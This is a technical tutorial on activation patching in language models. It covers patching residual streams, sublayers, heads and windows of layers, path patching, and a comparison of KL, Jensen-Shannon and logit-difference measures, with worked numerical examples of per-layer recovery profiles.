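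### What one sublayer adds

Because the residual stream is a running sum, the difference between the clean and corrupted streams is one too. Writing Δ for the clean value minus the corrupted value at one position,

Δh_ℓ = Δh_0 + (ΔAttn_1 + ΔMLP_1) + … + (ΔAttn_ℓ + ΔMLP_ℓ)

Patching the residual stream after layer ℓ inserts this entire sum, so the profile can stay high long after the layer that mattered. Patching the MLP output of layer ℓ inserts only the last term, so the profile should drop after the layer that mattered.

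The comparison isn't exact, because later layers respond to the patch. Suppose that, at the last token, the attention sublayer in layer 20 adds a signal that directly produces 0.6 of full recovery, and the MLP in layer 25 responds to that signal by adding the other 0.4. The residual-stream profile jumps from 0 to 1 at layer 20 and stays there, so it doesn't show layer 25's contribution. Patching the attention output in layer 20 also gives 1, because the MLP responds to the restored signal. Patching only the MLP output in layer 25 gives 0.4. The two sublayer effects add up to 1.4, so they can't be read as shares of a total.

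*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) reports profiles for patching the residual stream and for patching only the attention output, using prompts that tell a model not to use a certain word. When the model obeyed, replacing the residual stream at one position with its value from a baseline run had almost no effect up to layer 17, but raised the word's probability by 0.24 at layer 26 and 0.38 at layer 27. Patching only the attention output changed the probability by at most 0.10 at any layer. The residual stream in the late layers carried the effect of the instruction, but no single attention sublayer had produced that effect at that position.

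The effects of patching attention and MLP outputs can also peak at different depths. Poonia and Jain (2025), in *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching*, told Llama-3.2-1B to answer exam questions as, for example, an "Asian student" or a "good student", and patched between prompts that differed only in that one word. They overwrote sublayer outputs at every position, which doesn't guarantee full recovery because the residual stream these outputs are added to stays corrupted. Patching MLP outputs had the largest effect in layers 1 to 3, and patching attention outputs had the largest effect in layers 9 to 11. Patching the first MLP at the persona word alone worked nearly as well as patching it at every position. Poonia and Jain conclude that early MLPs build up information about the persona at that word and that attention in the middle layers passes it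 on.

The early peak does not show that the first MLP does anything specific to personas. Zhang and Nanda note that the first MLP in GPT-2 has a large effect on the output regardless of the task, and the same might be true of Llama. The patch at the persona word shows only that the effect begins there.

A single attention head is an even smaller target. Its output at a token is a weighted sum, α_1v_1 + α_2v_2 + …, where v_s is the information from token s and α_s is the attention weight on that token. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* patches the weights and values separately. Replacing the head's query, the vector that helps set the weights, changes how much each token contributes to the sum, while replacing the values changes the information being summed.

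However, patching a small component can fail to reveal its role. *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* found that writing one head's clean output into a corrupted residual stream had almost no effect. To test heads in layer 14, the study therefore also restored the residual stream after layer 13 at the same position, and used that restoration alone as the baseline. Denoising a single input to an AND gate similarly has no effect, because the other input is still corrupted.

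### Windows of layers

If patching one sublayer has little effect, researchers can patch several adjacent ones together. Meng and colleagues did this for MLPs, and Zhang and Nanda tested how much this changes the profile of effects across layers. They kept the GPT-2 XL set-up from their comparison of corruption methods, corrupting with noise and measuring the probability of the right answer. For each window of adjacent layers, they compared the effect of patching all the layers together with the sum of the effects of patching each one alone.

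| Layers in the window | Peak of the joint patch, relative to the summed single-layer effects |
|---|---|
| 3 | 1.40 times |
| 5 | 1.75 times |
| 10 | 1.59 times |

Patching single layers produced a fairly weak peak at layer 15. Zhang and Nanda offer two possible explanations for why patching a window has a stronger effect. One is that patching a whole window stops corrupted information from flowing through it. When only layer 15 is clean, the MLPs in layers 16 and 17 still receive a mostly corrupted stream and may write the wrong landmark back in. The other is that the layers in the window have a joint effect, such as strongly boosting the right answer, that none of them can have alone.

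Their experiment doesn't distinguish between the two possibilities, and only the second would mean that the layers in the window compute something jointly. Either way, a peak for a ten-layer window centred on layer 15 can't be attributed to layer 15 alone. Zhang and Nanda recommend trying single layers first and using windows only when the individual effects seem small.

Patching a window of layers matters less for the residual stream. At a given position, a patch after layer 14 overwrites the effects of patches after layers 10 to 13, so the earlier patches can contribute only through other tokens that attend to that position in between. Niu and colleagues patched the residual stream in windows of two and four layers. Recovery was generally higher than with single layers, but the different parts of the chart lost their effect in much the same order.

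Some studies extend the window to the end of the model. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Structure-Aware Numerical Reasoning in LLaMA 3.1 8B* (2026) patches each layer together with all the layers after it for most tokens, so that later corrupted states don't mask the effect. Each window then contains all the windows that start later, so a high value for the window starting at layer 10 may come entirely from layer 25. Only the change in value from one starting layer to the next is evidence about a particular layer.

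Using a window also assumes that the layers involved are adjacent. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* tests this on prompts such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is". It searches for a small set of layers that can process the name and still produce "German". Each layer in the set receives the output of the previous one in the set, while the layers in between hold states from the same prompt with Bill Gates's name instead. For Merkel, the search skips from the embeddings to layer 4 and then to layer 8.

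For most of the facts tested in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, the set had more than one layer, often not adjacent. Most facts also had at least one alternative set that worked. In these experiments, a layer receives input from a much earlier layer than usual, so the sets show what the model can do rather than what it normally does. Still, they suggest that a weak single-layer profile or a strong window may not fully show where a fact is retrieved.

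### From coarse to fine

Heimersheim and Nanda advise starting with large targets such as the residual stream, moving to smaller ones, and only then testing the connections between components. Combined with the two guaranteed results, this gives a practical order of work:

1. Patch the residual stream at every position of a few layers, and at the last position after the last layer. Recovery should be 1 each time, apart from rounding. Anything else points to a mistake in the code or in the matching of tokens.
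2. Patch the residual stream at one position, or one group of positions, for every layer. Rios-Sialer and colleagues sweep all 36 layers of their model first and then sweep token positions at the most important layers, in steps of 1, 5 or 10 tokens.
3. Where a profile rises or falls, patch the attention and MLP outputs separately. If the single-layer effects are small, try windows.
4. Patch individual heads in the attention sublayers that matter.
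5. Use path patching to find out which of the remaining components act on each other.

An ordinary patch affects everything downstream of it, while path patching limits the effect to one chosen route. *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026) does this for pairs of attention heads. It runs the clean prompt with an early head corrupted and saves the resulting output of a later head. It then runs the clean prompt again, replacing only the later head's output with the saved one. Any change in the prediction must have passed from the early head through the later one.

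Heimersheim and Nanda use path patching to distinguish two arrangements that can look the same under ordinary patching. Component A may affect the output only through B, or it may affect the output directly while B reads from A and strengthens or weakens the signal. The attention sublayer in layer 20 and the MLP in layer 25 were an example of the second arrangement. Ordinary patching gave the attention sublayer an effect of 1. Patching it while holding the MLP at its corrupted output leaves only the direct effect of 0.6. *A Circuit for Plural Reference* (2026) isolates the direct effects of attention heads in this way, restoring all later components to their original values.

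Poonia and Jain made a similar check on their persona results. They swapped each MLP's contribution only at the end of the model, where no later layer could process it. Only MLPs near the end had any direct effect. The large effect of layers 1 to 3 therefore depended entirely on how later layers processed their output.

Path patching comes last because the number of paths grows quickly with the number of heads. GPT-2 small has 12 layers of 12 heads, or 144 heads in total, but 9,504 pairs of heads in which one is in an earlier layer than the other. *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* (2026) keeps the search manageable by working in five stages and adding the strongest paths at each one. It also tests separately whether one head changes the information another head reads or the positions it attends to. The search ended with 38 of the 672 heads in the model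 it studies, which were enough to recover most of the behaviour.

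## Choosing the measure: KL, Jensen-Shannon or a single token

A patched run gives a probability for every token in the vocabulary, but a profile needs a single number for each layer. Researchers can calculate this number from the whole distribution or from one or two tokens. The choice matters because the same patch can recover 92% of a behaviour by one measure and 67% by another.

### The formulas

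Let p be the next-token distribution in the clean run and q the distribution in another run. The KL divergence of q from p is

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ_t p(t) ln( p(t) / q(t) )

where the sum covers every token t in the vocabulary. The divergence is 0 when the two distributions are identical, and it has no upper limit.

The order of p and q matters because the formula weights each token by its probability in the first distribution. If a token has a probability of one in a million in the clean run (p) and 10% in the patched run (q), with every other token scaled down to make room, KL(p ‖ q) is 0.11 and KL(q ‖ p) is 1.06. Swapping the token's two probabilities swaps these values. With the clean distribution first, the order Zhang and Nanda use, KL is large when a token that was likely in the clean run becomes very unlikely in the patched run.

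Jensen-Shannon divergence compares both distributions with their average, m:

JS(p, q) = ½ KL(p ‖ m) + ½ KL(q ‖ m), where m = ½(p + q)

The Jensen-Shannon divergence between p and q is symmetric. Since m(t), the average of p(t) and q(t), is always at least half of each, neither p(t)/m(t) nor q(t)/m(t) can exceed 2. The divergence therefore can't exceed ln 2, or about 0.693.

The Jensen-Shannon distance is the square root of this divergence and ranges from 0 to about 0.833. Unlike the divergence, it is a metric, so the distance from the corrupted run to the clean run is never more than the distance from corrupted to patched plus the distance from patched to clean. SciPy's `jensenshannon` returns the distance, which is easy to confuse with the divergence.

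The two most common single-token measures are the probability of the right answer r, which ranges from 0 to 1, and the logit difference between r and a chosen wrong answer r′:

LD = logit(r) − logit(r′) = ln( p(r) / p(r′) )

The two expressions are equal because the softmax divides both exponentials by the same sum. The logit difference can be any positive or negative number.

Recovery puts all these measures on one scale. For a divergence or distance D from the clean run, and for a score s such as a probability or logit difference, it is

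recovery = 1 − D(clean, patched) / D(clean, corrupted)

recovery = (s_patched − s_corrupted) / (s_clean − s_corrupted)

For KL, recovery is delta-KL, KL(clean ‖ corrupted) − KL(clean ‖ patched), divided by KL(clean ‖ corrupted). Recovery measured by a divergence can't exceed 1, because a divergence can't be negative. Recovery measured by logit difference exceeds 1 if the patched run favours the right answer more strongly than the clean run does.

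### One patch, five scores

Suppose the vocabulary has only four tokens, and patching one layer gives these distributions:

| Run | Paris | Rome | London | Madrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Corrupted | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Patched | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The KL divergences are

KL(clean ‖ corrupted) = 0.70 ln(0.70/0.10) + 0.20 ln(0.20/0.60) + 2 × 0.05 ln(0.05/0.15) ≈ 1.033

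KL(clean ‖ patched) = 0.70 ln(0.70/0.50) + 0.20 ln(0.20/0.30) + 2 × 0.05 ln(0.05/0.10) ≈ 0.085

so recovery is 1 − 0.085/1.033 ≈ 0.92. The same calculation for the other measures gives:

| Measure | Clean | Corrupted | Patched | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence from clean | 0 | 1.033 | 0.085 | 0.92 |
| Jensen-Shannon divergence from clean | 0 | 0.205 | 0.022 | 0.89 |
| Logit difference, Paris minus Rome | 1.253 | −1.792 | 0.511 | 0.76 |
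| Jensen-Shannon distance from clean | 0 | 0.453 | 0.148 | 0.67 |
| Probability of Paris | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.67 |

Most of the gap between 0.67 and 0.92 comes from how KL behaves near the clean distribution. If q differs from p by a small amount d(t) at each token, then

KL(p ‖ p + d) ≈ ½ Σ_t d(t)² / p(t)

KL has no term proportional to d, because the changes in a probability distribution add up to zero. It therefore grows roughly with the square of the change. The patched run is about a third as far from the clean run as the corrupted run is, so its divergence should be about a ninth as large, which gives a recovery of 1 − 1/9 ≈ 0.89.

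Jensen-Shannon divergence follows the same rule with ⅛ in place of ½, and it gives almost exactly this value. Jensen-Shannon distance is the square root of the divergence, which undoes the squaring, so it nearly agrees with probability. KL gives a slightly higher recovery because the corrupted run is too far from the clean run for the approximation to be accurate. The approximation gives a KL of 0.86 for the corrupted run, but the actual value is 1.03.

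By the same rule, a patch that closes half the gap has a KL recovery of about 0.75, and one that closes 90% of it has about 0.99. If one paper reports 92% recovery by KL and another reports 67% by probability, the effects may be the same size.

Noising starts from the clean run, so the squaring also makes its small effects hard to see. If noising one attention head moves the output a tenth as far as the full corruption does, the KL is only about a hundredth as large.

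The slope of KL is zero exactly at the clean distribution. This is a problem for attribution patching, a fast approximation that estimates the effects of many patches from one gradient. It multiplies the change in each activation by the slope of the measure in the unpatched run, so with KL every component would get a score of zero. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) does not use KL for this reason. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) avoids the problem by using gradients from inputs that blend the clean and corrupted prompts, where the slope isn't zero. According to *Beyond Patching* (2026), the KL version of this method removes the dependence on a task-specific logit difference.

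### The case for comparing whole distributions

KL and Jensen-Shannon divergence don't require the researcher to name a right answer, so they work even with a model that rarely gives one, such as the 781-million-parameter model in *Ablate and Rescue*.

This model has four parallel residual streams. To see which streams could replace each other, the researchers set two of them to zero at one layer, measured the KL divergence from the intact model, and then restored one of the two. With streams 0 and 2 at zero, restoring stream 0 removed 81% of the divergence on average, and restoring stream 2 removed 75%. With streams 1 and 3 at zero, restoring stream 3 removed 82%, and restoring stream 1 removed 67%.

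The study interprets streams 0 and 2 as redundant because either could restore much of the output, but recoveries of around 75% don't show redundancy by themselves. Suppose two streams don't overlap at all and each accounts for half of the change in the output. Restoring one would halve the distance to the intact model. KL grows roughly with the square of that distance, so it would fall to about a quarter, a recovery of 75%. This approximation is rough for a change as large as zeroing two streams.

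Whole-distribution measures also count shifts spread over many tokens. *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (Yan, Wu and Le, 2026) studied how hints about a user's identity change a model's film recommendations. The first token of the reply could begin any of many film titles, so there is no obvious right or wrong answer to score.

Yan and colleagues chose Jensen-Shannon divergence over KL because it is symmetric, bounded and stable when the distributions barely overlap. Suppose the first token of a film title has a probability of 30% in the clean run, where the prompt includes a hint, and one in a billion in the corrupted run, where it doesn't. A patch raises the probability to 0.1%. If one other token has all the remaining probability in each run, recovery is 74% by KL but only 3% by Jensen-Shannon divergence. The token is still 300 times less likely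 than in the clean run, so 3% seems the better description.

In the high-divergence examples that Yan and colleagues inspected, the top 20 tokens, out of vocabularies of 33,000 to 152,000, accounted for over 90% of the Jensen-Shannon divergence. These top tokens were the beginnings of titles associated with the identity in question, not common function words. Percentages like this work for Jensen-Shannon divergence because no token's contribution can be negative. With KL, a token's share can exceed 100%. In the four-token example, "Paris" contributes 1.36 to a total KL of 1.03 because the other three tokens have negative contributions.

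### Components that lower the right answer

A third argument for whole-distribution measures is that they detect components that hurt performance. In GPT-2 small, attention heads 10.7 (layer 10, head 7) and 11.10 make the model worse at identifying indirect objects. Zhang and Nanda changed the second "John" in each prompt and tested whether patching could find these heads. They counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the mean over all heads. They detected both heads with KL and with logit difference, but missed 11.10 with probability.

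Head 11.10 went undetected because a probability can't fall below zero. The right name had an average probability of only 0.03 in the corrupted run, so no patch could lower it by more than 0.03. The mean effect over all heads was 0.003 and the standard deviation was 0.015. A harmful head counted as detected only if its effect was at least two standard deviations below the mean, which is −0.027 or below. It therefore had to lower the right name's probability from 0.03 to 0.003 or less, and head 11.10 lowered it by only 0.022.

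When Zhang and Nanda corrupted the input with noise, the right name still had a probability of 0.13, which left more room for it to fall, and they detected both heads using probability. When they instead replaced all the names with unrelated ones, the right name had a probability of 0.0005, and they detected neither head using probability but both using logit difference. These results are a good reason not to rely on probability, but they don't favour KL over logit difference.

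A stronger argument for KL comes from automated searches for circuits. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) introduced an algorithm called ACDC, which starts with all the connections between a model's components and works backwards from the output. At each connection, it substitutes the corrupted activation and deletes the connection if the KL divergence from the full model rises by less than a chosen threshold.

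Conmy and colleagues also ran ACDC with task-specific measures and compared the results with circuits that other researchers had found by hand. In this comparison, a score of 1 means that the search separated the known connections perfectly from the rest, and a score of 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Task | Task-specific measure | Score with KL | Score with task-specific measure |
|---|---|---|---|
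| Identify the indirect object | Logit difference | 0.87 | 0.59 |
| Complete "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year | Probability difference | 0.85 | 0.46 |
| Complete a variable name in Python documentation | Logit difference | 0.98 | 0.97 |

ACDC found the harmful heads when it used KL with a low threshold, but it also included many heads outside the known circuit. It didn't find the harmful heads at any threshold when it used logit difference. This is expected because deleting a harmful head improves the logit difference, which the search is maximising. Searches using logit difference could also produce circuits that scored over 15 on the indirect-object task, while the full model scores 4.11. KL rises whenever the circuit's output departs from the full model's, even if the circuit becomes better at the task.

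Conmy and colleagues call KL the "least flawed" measure they tried, but its advantage depends on the search method. A gradient-based method did slightly better with the task-specific measures on all three tasks. The argument for KL is also weaker with an ordinary profile, because the researcher isn't maximising anything and a harmful component appears as a negative effect on the logit difference.

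### The case for logit difference

Heimersheim and Nanda recommend KL for comparing full outputs, but they trust logit difference most when measures disagree.

Their main reason is that logit difference is almost linear in the residual stream. If h is the final residual stream at the last token, and u_r and u_r′ are the rows of the unembedding matrix for the two answers, then

LD = (u_r − u_r′) · norm(h)

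Since h is the sum of the components' outputs, each component adds its own amount to the logit difference, apart from the effect of normalisation. A head that adds 1 does so whether the model starts out confident or unsure. But Heimersheim and Nanda note that adding 2 to a logit can raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it starts.

KL has a similar problem. Suppose there are only two tokens, and four layers each add 2 to the logit difference, taking it from −4 in the corrupted run to 4 in the clean run. If we restore the layers' contributions one after another, each accounts for this much of the recovery:

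| Measure | First layer | Second layer | Third layer | Fourth layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| KL divergence | 0.48 | 0.36 | 0.14 | 0.02 |
| Jensen-Shannon divergence | 0.24 | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.04 |
| Jensen-Shannon distance | 0.13 | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.19 |
| Probability | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.10 |

All four layers contribute equally, but KL makes the first appear to contribute half of the total and the last almost nothing. This affects any conclusion based on differences between neighbouring layers.

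When the clean run is very confident about a token r, KL(p ‖ q) is close to −ln q(r), so KL behaves much like the log-probability of the right answer. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that log-probability levels off once the right answer is the top guess, even if the model could still become much more confident. In their Eiffel Tower example with GPT-2 medium, this happens after layer 17.

Another advantage of logit difference is that components that raise both answers' logits equally don't affect it. Zhang and Nanda imagine an attention head that raises the logits of all names equally. It helps the model continue with a name, but not choose between "Mary" and "John". Restoring this head can change the KL and the probability of "Mary" without changing the logit difference. Using a closely matched pair of prompts reduces this problem for KL and probability.

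In general, KL also counts changes unrelated to the behaviour, such as probability shifting from one punctuation mark to another, and the total doesn't show which tokens' probabilities changed. With noising, it also doesn't show whether a change helped or hurt the behaviour, because the clean run has a KL of 0 from itself and any change raises the value. Removing a helpful head can therefore look the same as removing a harmful one.

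A KL value alone doesn't show whether a circuit has reversed the model's preference. On the variable-name task, the full model prefers the right name by an average of 0.48 logits. Conmy and colleagues searched using KL and found a circuit with 34 connections and a KL of 1.2 from the full model, but this circuit preferred the wrong name by 1.7 logits. A hand-made circuit of similar size did almost as badly.

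Logit difference can also mislead, as Heimersheim and Nanda acknowledge. The corrupted run usually favours the wrong answer, so a patch that only damages the model and flattens its output makes that answer less likely and raises the logit difference. In the four-token example, a completely flat output has a logit difference of 0, which counts as a recovery of 0.59.

KL can reveal severe damage of this kind. If the vocabulary had 50,000 tokens, nearly all of them impossible in the clean run, a flat output would have a KL recovery of about −8.6. But milder damage that only evens out the probabilities of "Paris" and "Rome" would raise the recovery by both measures. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend checking the two answers separately. Rios-Sialer and colleagues do this by reporting each answer's log-probability alongside the logit difference.

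### Answers with several options or several tokens

When a task has a known set of more than two possible answers, researchers can extend the logit difference to that set instead of comparing the whole vocabulary.

In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026), the model chooses one of ten labels, such as "Highly likely". The measure is the logit of the label chosen in the clean run minus the mean logit of the other nine. Poonia and Jain use a similar measure for multiple-choice questions, comparing the change in the right option's logit with the mean change over all four options. They point out that a component can support the right option by lowering the wrong ones, which the right option's logit alone wouldn't show.

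*Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the mean logit of a set of words for animate things minus the mean for a set of words for inanimate things, since no single word is the right answer. The study also tried using only the highest-scoring words in each set, in case irrelevant words diluted the signal, and using probabilities instead of logits. It kept the mean logit over all the words, which was stable across models, while the probability differences were compressed into a narrow range.

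Logit difference can also be computed without choosing a wrong answer in advance. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching* (Dura, Öztürk and Tekir, 2026) subtracts the highest logit among all the other tokens from the logit of the right one. However, the token with that highest logit may differ between the clean, corrupted and patched runs. The measure then no longer follows one fixed direction in the residual stream, so it loses some of the linearity that makes logit difference attractive.

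Answers that take several tokens cause trouble for both kinds of measure. If a model splits 125 and 130 into pieces that both begin with "1", the next-token distribution may be the same for both answers. Niu and colleagues avoid this in their study of bar charts by scoring the complete number. They add up the log-probabilities of its tokens, giving the model the earlier tokens of the answer each time:

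S(a) = Σ_t ln P(a_t | prompt, a_1, …, a_(t−1))

They then subtract the score of the corrupted chart's answer from that of the clean chart's answer and use the result like a logit difference.

The position also matters because a whole-distribution measure only detects changes in the model's prediction for the next token. *Encoded Early, Used Late* (2026) patched information about a conversation partner's expertise and found KL and Jensen-Shannon divergences of around 10⁻⁸. It instead reported measures such as the overlap between the five most likely tokens before and after patching, which fell from 0.97 in the first layers to about 0.67 by layer 32.

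A KL of 10⁻⁸ means that no token's probability changed by more than about 0.01 percentage points. The model was probably almost certain of its next token, and the patch only reordered very unlikely alternatives. In that case, the near-zero KL is accurate, and the change in overlap overstates the effect on the output. It would be better to measure at a later position in the reply, where the partner's expertise affects what the model writes.

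### Choosing and reporting

Sometimes the choice makes little difference. Sun and colleagues compared KL with a measure based on the model's internal activations, using one task in Llama-3.1-8B, and the maps of important components looked nearly identical. When Yan and colleagues replaced Jensen-Shannon divergence with a symmetric version of KL or with total variation distance (half the sum of the absolute changes in probability), 7 to 9 of their top 10 layers stayed the same. All three measures compare whole distributions, so this result doesn't show whether a logit difference would have picked out the same layers.

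Zhang and Nanda found a larger disagreement when they patched MLP outputs in GPT-2 XL on factual prompts. They summed the effects over all layers at the subject's last token and divided by the effects at its middle tokens.

| Corruption | Ratio by probability | Ratio by logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Token replacement | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

The last token of the subject mattered much more than the middle tokens when measured by probability. When measured by logit difference, it mattered only slightly more with token replacement, and less than the middle tokens with noise. The logit-difference results therefore seem to weaken Meng and colleagues' claim that the model retrieves facts at the last token of the subject.

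Two measures may pick out different components of the same mechanism. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, ran ACDC repeatedly on a copying task in five models. The circuits contained different connections, even when the input tokens came from the same frequency range, but they worked about equally well when tested on other inputs. A difference between two measures is therefore more convincing if it is larger than the difference between repeated runs with one measure.

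*MIB* (2025), a benchmark for circuit-finding methods, uses logit difference but notes that no choice is perfect, because the measure helps to define the task. A reasonable rule is to start from what the researcher wants to explain:

- If each prompt has a clear right answer and a natural wrong one, use logit difference. If there are several known options, use one of its extensions.
- If there is no such set of answers, or the question is whether a patch restores the output as a whole, compare the whole distributions. Jensen-Shannon measures are safer than KL when the clean and corrupted runs favour different tokens, and the distance avoids most of the squaring. In either case, list the tokens that changed most.
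- Don't rely on probability alone, or on accuracy or rank, to explore a model. Accuracy and rank change only when an answer crosses a threshold, so they can miss a component that makes a real but partial contribution.

Heimersheim and Nanda advise computing many measures, since this takes little compute compared with running the model. Saving the full next-token logits from every patched run lets researchers calculate them all later. Dura and colleagues report Jensen-Shannon divergence for the whole output and their logit margin for the answer. If both improve, the patch has probably restored the choice of answer and much of the rest of the output. If the logit margin improves but the output moves further from the clean run, the patch may have disrupted the model's computation or pushed the margin past its clean-run value.

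## Computing a per-layer KL profile, with a worked example

Once a researcher has saved the logits from every run, computing a KL profile takes only a few lines of arithmetic. Papers use labels like "KL by layer" for at least four different quantities, and two of these can point to different layers even when computed from the same runs.

### Four quantities with similar names

Let patched_ℓ be the next-token distribution after a patch at layer ℓ, and let R_ℓ be the recovery there.

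| Quantity | Formula | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Delta-KL | KL(clean ‖ corrupted) − KL(clean ‖ patched_ℓ) | How much closer the patch brings the output to the clean run |
| Disturbance | KL(unpatched ‖ patched_ℓ) | How far the patch moves the output, in any direction |
| Increment | R_ℓ − R_(ℓ−1) | How much recovery changes from one layer to the next |
| Lens KL | KL(final output ‖ lens output at layer ℓ) | How far a direct reading of layer ℓ is from the model's prediction |

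Zhang and Nanda use delta-KL, which is positive when the patch restores the behaviour and negative when it moves the output further from the clean run. They don't normalise delta-KL, although they always normalise logit difference.

Disturbance is never negative, so it can't distinguish a patch that restores the behaviour from one that does something else. *Ablate and Rescue* describes its patching score this way, as the KL divergence between the original and patched distributions. In the four-token example from the preceding section, the corrupted run gives "Paris" a probability of 0.10, "Rome" 0.60, and "London" and "Madrid" 0.15 each. Suppose a patch changes these to 0.05, 0.15, 0.60 and 0.20 respectively, so the model now answers "London". The disturbance is 0.65, about the same as for a patch that almost completely restores "Paris". Delta-KL is −0.68, which shows that the patch made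 the output worse.

With noising, the unpatched run is the clean run, so disturbance is the divergence from the clean output. Dividing it by KL(clean ‖ corrupted) gives a damage score that is 0 when the patch has no effect and 1 when it does as much damage as the full corruption.

Lens KL requires no intervention, so one ordinary run gives the whole curve. *From Words to Amino Acids* (Siji, Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues, 2026) plots this curve for ESM2, a family of models trained on protein sequences, using a tuned lens, which is a logit lens with a small trained adjustment for each layer. The divergence from the final output fell slowly towards the later layers.

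A patched run includes the layers after ℓ, which the lens skips. If layer 10 holds "Eiffel Tower" in a form that layer 20 turns into "Paris", patching layer 10 could restore the answer completely while the lens KL there is still high. The two plots can still look like mirror images, because the lens KL has to reach 0 at the model's output and recovery at the last token has to reach 1.

### The algorithm

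These steps give a denoising profile for one site, such as the residual stream at the last token:

1. Choose the prompt pairs, the site and the output position to score before looking at any patched results.
2. Run the clean prompt. Save the activation at the site in every layer, and save the output logits.
3. Run the corrupted prompt and save its output logits.
4. Compute the baseline divergence, B = KL(clean ‖ corrupted). Drop the pair if B is below a threshold fixed in advance.
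5. For each layer ℓ, run the corrupted prompt again, overwrite the activation at the site with its clean value, and save the output logits.
6. For each layer, compute delta-KL, D_ℓ = B − KL(clean ‖ patched_ℓ).
7. Repeat steps 2 to 6 for every pair. For each layer, add up D_ℓ over the pairs and divide by the sum of B. This is the recovery, R_ℓ.
8. Subtract each layer's recovery from the next layer's to get the increments. Start from R_0 = 0 if the embedding at the site is the same in both prompts.
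9. Resample the pairs to get an interval for each recovery and increment.

*MechRL* (2026) normalises KL in the same way. It trains an agent to remove connections from GPT-2 small and scores the remaining circuit as 1 − KL/KL_cut, where KL_cut is the divergence with every connection cut. Cutting a connection replaces its value with the corrupted one, so KL_cut plays the same role as B.

### Six layers, worked through

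Suppose a model has six layers, and patching the residual stream at the last token gives the outputs in the table. The clean and corrupted distributions are the same as before, so B is 1.033.

| Layer | Paris | Rome | London | Madrid | KL from clean | Delta-KL | Recovery | Increment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 1.033 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.58 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.912 | 0.121 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
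| 3 | 0.30 | 0.46 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.339 | 0.694 | 0.67 | 0.55 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.085 | 0.947 | 0.92 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.66 | 0.22 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.004 | 1.029 | 0.996 | 0.08 |
| 6 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 | 1.033 | 1 | 0.004 |

For layer 3, the calculation is

KL(clean ‖ patched_3) = 0.70 ln(0.70/0.30) + 0.20 ln(0.20/0.46) + 2 × 0.05 ln(0.05/0.12) ≈ 0.339

D_3 = 1.033 − 0.339 = 0.694

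R_3 = 0.694/1.033 ≈ 0.67

Recovery rises from 0.12 at layer 2 to 0.67 at layer 3, an increment of 0.55, which is more than half of the total. By this measure, the behaviour seems to switch at layer 3, and the last two layers hardly matter.

Other measures give a different picture of the same six outputs:

| Layer | KL recovery | Logit-difference recovery | Probability recovery | Disturbance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
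| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.002 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.45 | 0.33 | 0.117 |
| 4 | 0.92 | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.377 |
| 5 | 0.996 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.688 |
| 6 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.794 |
| Largest rise | Layer 3 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 |

Measured by logit difference, the rise is spread over later layers. The increments at layers 3, 4 and 5 are 0.38, 0.31 and 0.19, so layer 3's is only slightly larger than layer 4's. With KL, the increment at layer 3 is more than twice the one at layer 4.

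Disturbance rises most at layer 5, where the KL recovery is almost flat. KL divergence changes slowly near its reference distribution. Delta-KL uses the clean run as its reference, so the last steps towards that run look small, while disturbance here uses the corrupted run, so the first steps away from it look small. If a metric is described only as "the KL divergence caused by the patch", readers can't tell which end of the profile looks flatter than it should.

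### Combining many prompt pairs

Recovery is a ratio, so it becomes unstable when the clean and corrupted runs have almost the same score. *Query Circuits* (2025) gives examples from multiple-choice questions, where the score is the probability of the right option minus the average probability of the wrong ones. On one question, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct scored −0.04 with the clean prompt and −0.16 with the corrupted one. Because this gap was only 0.12, a circuit that scored 0.10 got a normalised score of 2.15. On another question, a circuit's normalised score was −1.57.

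KL recovery can't exceed 1, but a small baseline can still make it very negative. Suppose patching one layer gives these results for three pairs:

| Pair | Baseline KL | KL after the patch | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 0.02 | 0.08 | −3.00 |

The three recoveries average −0.50, which describes none of the pairs well. Dividing the summed delta-KL by the summed baselines gives 2.24/3.02, or 0.74. Without the third pair, the two methods give 0.75 and 0.77.

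Even with well-behaved data, the order of averaging and dividing can affect the results. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* reports that the known indirect-object circuit scores lower when researchers average the logit differences before converting to a percentage than when they average the percentages. The circuit matched the full model on average but not on many individual prompts, so the paper recommends reporting the worst case as well as the average.

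A ratio of sums is usually the safer choice for KL, but it weights each pair by its baseline. A pair with a baseline of 10 counts as much as ten pairs with a baseline of 1, and because KL has no upper limit, a few pairs can dominate the result. Plotting the median recovery next to the ratio of sums will show whether this has happened.

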